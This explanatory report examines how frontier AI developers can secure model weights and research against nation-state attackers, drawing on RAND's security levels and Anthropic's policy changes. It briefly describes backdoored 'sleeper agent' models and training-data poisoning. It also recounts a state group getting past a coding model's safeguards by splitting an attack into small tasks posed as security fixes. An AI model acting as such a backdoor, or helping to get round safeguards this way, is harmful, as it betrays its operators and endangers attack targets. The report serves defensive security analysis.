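# Securing AI developers against nation-state attackers: what companies can do alone and where governments come in

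## State attackers, security levels and where AI developers stand

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most important part of a finished model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The companies also hold research ideas, training code and unreleased models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want all of this, and they can do things an ordinary hacker can't, such as recruit company staff, tamper with equipment and spend years on one operation.

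People who work on the subject disagree about whether private companies can withstand a foreign intelligence service without government help. Some think the companies need the state's support, while others think industry can build most of the defence itself. Others would put government in charge, and sceptics consider security against states unattainable or too expensive. The disagreement is partly about the facts of what the attackers are after, how strong they are, and how well the companies defend themselves now.

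### What a foreign service would want

Model weights are the most obvious target. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplies most of the field's vocabulary, cited training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at approaching $1 billion. Someone who steals the weights avoids this cost. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

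A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that the thief can also remove the safety training done before release. Other safeguards are separate from the weights, so a stolen copy would lack them from the start. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company document of that name, Anthropic's Fable 5 has exactly the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 differs in having broader blocking classifiers, programs that screen the model's use. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

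The risk of a state obtaining such a model is no longer only commercial. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. A rival state that obtained those discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

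Attackers can steal ideas as well as model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen technique takes longer to use but can improve every later model if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers. Techniques are also far easier to take. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing the transfer, but a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a conversation.

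An intelligence service may also want to damage a model rather than steal it. Thiergart expects this temptation to grow as AI systems take over AI research, because a lead of weeks could then become permanent and a setback could lose a state the race. Even a state that has caught up would therefore have a motive to attack. Crude sabotage targets buildings and power supplies. In a 2025 study described in TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultancy Gladstone AI claimed that a $20,000 attack could close a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The method is blacked out in the published version, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

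Subtler sabotage would change the model itself. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared. It also cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 planted examples in the training data were enough to steer a model's answers. If a company uses an altered model to train its successors, they may inherit the flaw. These laboratory results show that the technique works, but not that a foreign intelligence service has used it on a commercial model.

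RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of model weights. It explicitly excludes tampering, outages, and the protection of code and ideas. A company could therefore rank high on RAND's scale and still lose its best techniques through a departing researcher.

### RAND's grades of attack and defence

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen employees of frontier AI companies, and searched the public record for attacks that had worked in practice. From this research, the team compiled a list of 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories.

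Fifteen of the 38 attack vectors are hacking in the ordinary sense: running unauthorised code (four), abusing existing credentials (four), undermining the system that controls access (four) and bypassing that system (three). Another five are specific to AI, including distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs) and the compromise of machine-learning software. The other eighteen, nearly half the list, fall outside what a corporate security team deals with in a normal week: unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping (three); physical intrusion, up to armed break-in and military takeover (seven); attacks through suppliers (three); and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting people (five).

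RAND grades attackers on five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). The grade depends on the effort behind a single operation, so the same hacker group can be OC2 in a routine operation and OC3 when it cares more about the target.

| Grade | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted attempts | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 |
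| OC2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has less skill and money but real access) | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
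| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures understate the jump between OC3 and OC4. An OC4 team also has what RAND calls state resources, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. An OC5 team draws on access that its government has built up over decades. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations.

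RAND's experts then scored how likely one operation of each grade was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with basic defences. Each score covers a single attempt, so an attacker who tries repeatedly has a better chance. For example, if each attempt has a 5 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent (these numbers are illustrative and not from RAND). The experts judged eight of the 38 vectors probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these eight.

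Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, answer the five grades of attacker. They are cumulative, so that SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

A company can reach SL1 by using modern cloud services with sensible settings, such as multifactor login and access logs, and giving staff basic security training. SL2 requires it to do the same things thoroughly. The company keeps the weights only on servers, a key management system holds the encryption keys, guards control access to the data centre and outsiders review the security. SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

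At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has some foothold. It keeps the weights in a few restricted places, and authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also runs an insider-threat programme and has an elite outside "red team" attack it to find gaps. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights.

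SL4 requires four such layers. At critical points the company can no longer rely on software assurances, and hardware has to limit how fast data can leave. Confidential computing, a chip feature that shields data even while the processor works on it, protects the weights in use. The company bans unauthorised devices, vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and employs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies before. SL5 requires eight layers. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use, everybody who approaches them has an escort, and hardware and software come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

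Even SL5, the highest security level, does not guarantee protection against state attackers. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart most" standard state operations, and an SL5 system as one that could "plausibly" be claimed to thwart most top-priority ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The higher levels are therefore a compromise between people who see different parts of a mostly secret record, whereas the lower levels are based on shared experience.

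### How a service gets past defences that stop criminals

At a company that fully meets SL3, a criminal group that tricked an employee out of a password could reach the software interface in front of the weights, but it would get no further. The stolen account could not copy the weights file, anything unusual would need a second person's approval, and the monitoring team would see the attempt.

A foreign intelligence service can start with the same account and go further. A recruited employee explains how the interface works and who monitors it. A compromised supplier has delivered equipment that the company's software runs on. The service also keeps a stock of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and can use several against the two remaining layers. Each defence works as intended, but the interface still depends on the security of the machine beneath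 it, and the approval rule on the reliability of the people who give approvals.

RAND draws the same conclusion from a simpler case, in which the security of the main copy of the weights does not matter because a less protected copy exists elsewhere. Extra spending against one category of attack cannot make up for a gap in another. RAND's levels therefore combine measures across all the categories, and a company cannot reach a higher level with better firewalls alone.

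### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. If accurate, the rating means that the companies' defenses protect against criminals and other non-state attackers but could fail against highly skilled hackers working for a government, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

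Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, was harsher, telling the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal. Her wording fits the cumulative scale, on which a company with most of the SL3 measures is still at SL2.

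According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It said it was investing in stronger safeguards, and that no leading AI developer had reached the level required. The admission about its own defences deserves some weight, since a company gains little by making it, but Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' networks, so its claim about them deserves less.

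The same report describes an ordinary lapse in access control. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access path had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or reached the core networks. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but it had not detected the problem itself. The security blog's reading of the report also highlights that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters.

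Anthropic's candour is limited as evidence because outsiders cannot check whether its disclosures are complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi thought better of the company after reading its risk report, on the presumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

In the model card published with Gemini 2.5, Google stated that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2", as AI Frontiers reported in August 2025. This means that Google itself compared its security measures with RAND's list, not that the measures withstood an attempted break-in. The statement also concerns a model that newer ones have since replaced.

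In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, while some others were "at a much lower security point". Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about forty people from across the industry who want to make the highest level available to US companies, so she talks to the people who run these defences. She said this was her own estimate and noted that nobody states such things publicly.

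A company's security can also be too uneven for a single number to describe. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report lists what OpenAI had introduced by mid-2025. The company kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet, blocked every outside connection that lacked specific approval, and installed fingerprint scanners at some doors. Staff working on the model that became o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Isolated storage appears on RAND's list only at SL4, so a company may well have it and still lack an item from SL3.

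None of these ratings is a public audit, which would need a fixed standard, an independent examiner and a published finding. RAND described its own benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and said that grading real systems is difficult and even controversial. The assessments behind the *Financial Times* figure are not public. Anthropic and Google reported on themselves, and Rosen and Thiergart gave expert opinions without publishing their evidence. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because an exact list of a company's security gaps would help attackers.

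Still, the journalists' sources, a former White House official, the head of an industry task force and one of the companies concerned all put the leading developers' established defences at around SL3 or lower, despite having quite different interests. They may have influenced one another, since they belong to a small circle. But none of them claims that any developer could reliably keep out a state service, and a company that had reached SL4 would have a strong commercial reason to tell its customers.

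### Known incidents and feared ones

Few break-ins at AI developers are publicly known. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design their models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers. If the hacker worked alone, the attack belongs in RAND's two lowest grades. In that case it reveals little about what a state can do, though it is still fairly good evidence of how exposed a leading company's ideas were at the time.

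Other cases resulted from carelessness. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Insiders have also taken documents. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who took more than 500 on chip design.

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both ended up in public circulation, whereas an intelligence service would normally keep stolen weights secret. No company or government has publicly confirmed that a foreign service took the weights of a frontier model.

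The Gladstone AI study comes closest to such a claim. Gladstone AI told TIME it had learned of an attack on a top US company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was lost, and of an attempted attack on another site that could have disabled it for months. This information came from conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators. Gladstone AI did not name the companies or the attackers, and "intellectual property" might mean model weights or something much less valuable.

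The lack of publicly known thefts by states offers little reassurance, because copying leaves the original in place and the victim may not notice. RAND noted that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Any count of known cases will therefore be too low, especially for the best attackers. This does not mean that a theft has happened. The case for stronger security rests on the value of the target, the ratings above, and states' record against other well-guarded targets, including US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme.

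### What AI tools do to the grades

RAND grades attackers by their people, time and money, and AI systems now supply some of the labour and time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026. In it, the company wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. A more relevant case is a workshop for making software exploits, which Chinese undergraduates ran, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so the attackers in these cases used its less restricted ones.

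An earlier case, involving a state attacker, shows the saving in labour more exactly. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assessed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Just Security reported that the group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets and achieved "a handful of successful intrusions". The group got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks and pretending the purpose was to fix security flaws. AI agents carried out up to 90 per cent of the attack on their own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*.

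Anthropic's Frontier Red Team later observed that the campaign had used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers do. It differed in its scaffolding, the code around the model that let it link the stages of an attack without a human at each step. Other people can copy such code, which is the main reason to expect a method that began with a state to reach groups with far fewer staff.

Anthropic's general statement about the "gap" deserves some caution, because the company sees only the misuse of its own products and sells the models it warns about. A handful of intrusions among 30 targets also doesn't prove that the same method would work on a well-defended AI company. Still, the trend is hard to dispute. Thiergart reported that as early as May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's model o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run.

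AI-assisted attacks still fit RAND's attacker grades, because RAND defined the grades by equivalence, so an operation "comparable to" ten professionals belongs to OC3 even if two people and many AI agents carry it out. However, RAND's assignment of defences to levels goes out of date. RAND placed each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could, in the experts' view in 2024, carry out the corresponding attack, and it warned that feasibility might change a good deal over time. It asked for two independent layers at SL3 but four at SL4, because state attackers hold large numbers of zero-days. Once a criminal group can produce zero-days in quantity with an AI model, two layers are too few for SL3.

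AI supplies only part of what separates OC4 from OC3. A language model cannot give a gang legal cover or a tap on a national telephone network, and it is little help in getting a trusted colleague hired at a data centre three years in advance. Hacking therefore becomes easier first, while most of the physical and human attack vectors remain with states. A developer that meets every requirement on RAND's 2024 SL3 list may be less safe from criminals than SL3 is meant to make it, and it is no closer to stopping a foreign intelligence service.

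## The view that companies need the state's help

People who want the state involved often start from RAND's 2024 judgement that reaching SL5 would probably take the national security community's help, although that judgement is hedged and concerns only the highest security level. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, later turned the judgement into a plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). Nevo wrote that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to protect them.

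Brianna Rosen's opinion that OpenAI and Anthropic do not even fully meet SL3 makes the problem look more urgent, but it does not show that companies need the state's help, because most SL3 measures need only money and good management. Supporters of state involvement have to show that the higher levels require something companies cannot simply buy. Five things might qualify: secret knowledge of attackers' methods, legal powers to pursue them, the ability to vet staff as a state does, influence over hardware suppliers, and a commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

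### What companies lack

The best state operations stay secret, so a company that studies only public cases may prepare for the wrong attacks. Intelligence agencies know more, from spying on foreign services and from running such operations themselves. Nevo wants US agencies to collect intelligence on threats to AI systems, and to speed up security clearances so that key people in the industry can read it. Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter, because commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques.

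Companies could acquire some of this knowledge. They can hire former intelligence officers, as RAND calls for at SL4, and the NSA could teach them its methods for auditing code, which is another of Nevo's suggestions. But a company cannot lawfully recruit an agent inside a foreign intelligence service or tap that service's communications. However much it spends, it will still depend on a government to warn it that a particular service is targeting it.

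A company's powers of investigation are limited too. It can examine its own machines and accounts, but it cannot search a suspect's home, compel a telephone company to hand over records or arrest anyone. US law also forbids it to break into an attacker's computers, even to delete its own stolen files. These limits are legal, and there is a good reason to keep the ban on break-ins, since a company that struck back at a foreign intelligence service could draw its government into a conflict. The limits matter less for SL5 than one might expect, because the measures RAND lists at that level are defensive and Nevo's plan does not include retaliation by companies. The state's powers are useful mainly for deterring attackers and for following up suspicions that a company cannot resolve itself.

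Current law causes part of the gap in vetting. Nevo proposes that two US agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for counterintelligence, design a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems. This may require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. If Congress made such exceptions, companies could do much more of the vetting themselves. They still could not see secret files on foreign agents and their contacts, so officials would have to do that part of the check and pass on the result.

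No AI developer makes all of its own chips, network equipment and power systems, so at SL5 each needs suppliers it can trust completely. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans included buying employees' devices directly from vetted manufacturers. That helps with laptops, but much less with a data centre full of components from many countries. Nevo wants the Department of Commerce to trace those components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes on which someone could tamper with them. The government could then draw up a list of trusted suppliers and perhaps pay for domestic production of the most critical parts.

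This gap seems the most likely of the five to shrink without the state's help. AI developers and cloud companies are such large customers that a chipmaker would find it hard to ignore a joint demand for better security features. But they cannot buy technology that the government withholds, and according to Nevo, it has withheld some anti-tamper technology in the past because of its sensitivity.

The fifth gap is in companies' motive to defend against attacks. Nevo acknowledges that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but they bear only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign intelligence service plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the flaw does not reduce the company's peacetime profits. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* makes the same point about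 theft. The Chinese military already uses American open-source models and would probably use stolen ones, and models that are good at hacking could support operations against US critical infrastructure.

Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and removes a 10 per cent chance of theft. If the theft would cost the company $4 billion and the rest of the country $40 billion, the measure is worth $400 million to the company and $4.4 billion to the country as a whole. A company that considers only its shareholders will not pay for it, even though the total benefit is more than four times the cost.

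Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Its spending also does less good if a rival with a similar model remains easy to steal from, since thieves can target the rival instead. Nevo cited companies' published commitments as evidence that they were not planning to close the gap voluntarily. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These commitments date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have built stronger security than they promised.

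The problem of motive is also one of principle, in the sense that better technology would not remove it. But a government could deal with it without sharing any secrets. It could require every developer to meet the same standard, make developers liable for the damage after a theft, or pay for the protection itself. The argument from incentives therefore supports regulation or public money, while the arguments from intelligence and vetting support help from the security agencies, and someone can accept either case and reject the other.

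### A national sprint

Nevo's programme has five areas of work: software, hardware, personnel, facilities, and security operations that serve all the companies, such as the test attacks and intelligence reports. The software work is meant to address the amount of code the companies have to defend, which can run to billions of lines at a leading developer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools that rewrite insecure programs while preserving what they do. It would also make formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, usable by non-experts.

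Facilities are the most expensive part. Nevo judges that no existing site could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state, and that nobody is likely to build one without government support. The work would begin with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale SL5 data centres would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

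Nevo wants the White House to coordinate the effort over two to three years, but gives no date by which SL5 should exist and no total cost for the other four areas. According to a summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, SL5 would take up to five years of research and development. If that is more accurate, a two- to three-year effort would produce some of the tools and a few pilot sites, and the full-scale data centres would come later.

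Nevo wants the tools for SL5 to be ready in case models become important enough to national security to need them, but does not ask companies to operate at SL5 now. Nevo also argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress. This makes the proposal much easier to accept. It is weaker where it offers the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need protection. A foreign service may already have copied the weights by then, and moving the model would not undo that.

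A group of rich companies could fund much of the programme, including code-rewriting tools, formal verification and better security features in chips, perhaps through a body such as the SL5 Task Force. The government is useful for this work as a funder and coordinator. It is necessary only for the intelligence reports, the attacks that use secret techniques, the deeper background checks and the release of restricted technology.

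### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic offers the best test of the argument because it once required its future models to be secured against states, then dropped the requirement and publicly explained why. The requirement was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023. Early versions of the policy required a model that reached a certain dangerous capability to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). These levels do not correspond exactly to RAND's.

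Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May of that year. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security and related work to meet it. The measures in the plans it had published the previous October, none of which needed a government's help, included requiring several people to approve access to the model weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and regularly searching its premises for listening devices.

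But the standard left out states that specifically targeted Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups of similar ability. Version 2.2 also widened an exclusion for insiders, from only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to every insider under a foreign state's control and every "sophisticated" one. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These employees were best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic's controls still applied to them, but the company did not have to show that the controls would stop them.

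Anthropic justified this by arguing that the models covered by ASL-3 did not warrant the extra protection, not by saying that it needed the state's help. It argued that the main danger was that the models would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, which required many people to have an unguarded model. A jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, was more likely to give them one than a theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable for that danger, but it does not address what a state might do with the same weights. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models, so the change also made the new standard easier to meet.

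Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. This level of security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, but it believed that the policy's safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

Nine months later the company was much less confident. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that the stronger measures in its earlier policy might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an illustration, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore made security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" a recommendation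 for the whole industry, which Anthropic would promote but could not promise to follow alone.

The RAND passage that Anthropic quoted describes SL5, but the level Anthropic had moved from its own requirements to its advice for the industry was SL4. SL4 is certainly hard, but the passage does not show that a company can't reach it alone. To support that claim, Anthropic relies on the argument that a company that paused to build strong defences while its competitors carried on would lose its place at the frontier, and the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

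Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps SL4 as an industry-wide recommendation and does not mention SL5. The recommendation applies when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It also applies when AI can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In this second case, Anthropic also thinks developers should be able to contain malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, which is far more than it required of itself in 2025.

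Anthropic commits to this standard in only two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will do so too, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, where several companies have similarly capable models and some are careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

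Anthropic's public roadmap contains more concrete plans. By 1 July 2027, the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements to protect its model weights and training process. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, as it builds more of its own. In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but by its own dates, the threshold that calls for SL4 could be reached several months before the main security improvements are due.

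The roadmap also contains some evidence about what a company can do without the state. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, which RAND requires at SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security practices, though without matching physical security, mostly to measure how much the practices would reduce productivity. It had also started adding the necessary controls to its ordinary systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. None of this amounts to SL5, but it suggests that, for isolated networks at least, the obstacle is lost research productivity rather than a lack of secret knowledge that only the state has.

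### Whether the argument excuses weak security

If a company can say that real security requires the government, it has a convenient explanation for lacking that security. It can postpone expensive measures, blame the political climate and keep releasing more capable models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself what counts as one. Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, took a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They wrote that the company had weakened its future security commitments, though not its existing protections, and they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to lower their own.

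Anthropic replies that safety depends on what all developers do, and that a promise nobody else keeps may only give the lead to less careful companies. It can also point out that the promise was never absolute, since a footnote to version 2.2 reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed this history in a post written in his own name, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), but accepted that people could easily have thought the policy more binding than it was. Williams and Freund largely agree with the company here, and think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would break in practice.

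The reply is convincing for measures that slow down research. If working on an isolated network makes every experiment take longer, a company that does so alone may fall behind. The reply is much weaker for measures that mainly cost money or cause inconvenience, such as better guards, stricter access rules or a larger security team. A company can pay for those without stopping its research, and it has some commercial reason to do so, since it would itself lose a great deal from a theft.

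It is also unclear whether Anthropic asks for the help it says it needs. In the 2025 footnote it promised that, if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund found in March 2026 that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. Since then Anthropic has published a framework for policymakers and set itself two further policy goals, one on independent evaluators inside AI companies and one on the pace of AI development. Both goals could help with careless competitors, but neither concerns intelligence on attackers, background checks or tests by government hackers, which private spending cannot replace.

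## The view that industry can build most of it itself

Most of what RAND lists at SL5 is engineering and management work on networks, chips, buildings and approval procedures. People who favour an industry-led effort think AI developers, cloud providers and data-centre owners can start this work now and turn to the state for the few things they cannot get elsewhere. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force has set out this view in the most detail. By March 2026 its technical side alone had about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

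In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, would require industry and government to work together. But she thought several of the government's usual methods would not suit AI companies. In her view, strict compartments for information would slow research too much, and engineers would refuse to move to data centres in the desert. She wanted to adapt the government's methods where possible and invent new ones elsewhere.

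Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned this approach into a first draft of a technical standard. They want companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to have it running within six months of that decision. Some of the people who would have to build such a system helped design it. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though a note says that contributors do not necessarily endorse the text.

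The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls are general and leave details for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people for certain commands and lets the organisation decide which commands. For 43 controls in 10 families, Thiergart and colleagues keep the catalogue's wording and add what SL5 requires, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what would change. They chose these 43 because these controls take years to prepare. A complete standard would need many more, and the Task Force plans to build on the Pentagon's rules for classified data in the cloud.

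The paper mainly considers a company that is close to automating its own AI research. It assumes that by then a model will be worth more for research inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, so the proposed network has no part that the public can reach. The design depends heavily on this assumption, because a company that kept selling the same model would need another copy of the weights outside the protected network, and a foreign service would go after that copy. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a company could run finished models at SL5 at all.

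### An isolated network with a stricter one inside

The outer network is not connected to the internet or any other outside system. It can cover several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, so researchers would not have to move to the desert. Encrypted lines connect the sites. At each connection, traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

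This network contains "Weight Enclaves", small networks for the systems that handle the weights directly. These systems are used to train, fine-tune and run the model, and to study its internal workings. Each enclave stays within one facility.

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new training method. She writes the code in a secured office on the outer network. The code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it can enter the enclave, where nobody may write and run code interactively. Her results come back through a deliberately narrow link. Experiments that AI models design themselves run on the outer network, in confined machines with few privileges. This lets quick, untested work continue away from the weights.

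This arrangement protects weights better than it protects ideas. Far more people need to read research code than need access to the weights, so the code sits on the outer network. That network is isolated too, but a researcher can still remember a technique and take it outside.

Under the single-facility rule, enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, and any transfer too large for the narrow link has to travel on encrypted disks. Companies that train one model across several data centres might have to stop doing so or find a very different method. Thiergart and colleagues ask other experts whether anyone can secure long-distance lines well enough against a state to relax the rule.

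### Chips that shut out their own host

To protect weights in use, the draft relies on a demanding form of the confidential computing that RAND lists at SL4. In most data centres, the AI chip, or accelerator, trusts the host computer that controls it, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights. In the draft's design, the accelerator receives encrypted weights and blocks the host from its memory before decrypting them. It runs the computation, encrypts whatever has to leave, and only then restores the host's access. Accelerators that work together also encrypt the traffic between them.

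In remote attestation, an accelerator must provide a signed report on its identity and configuration before a system sends it any weights. The manufacturer builds the signing key into the hardware, so a compromised host cannot forge the signature. The weights remain readable inside the chip during the computation, so the draft also requires protection against physical tampering, such as a chip that erases its secrets when someone opens it.

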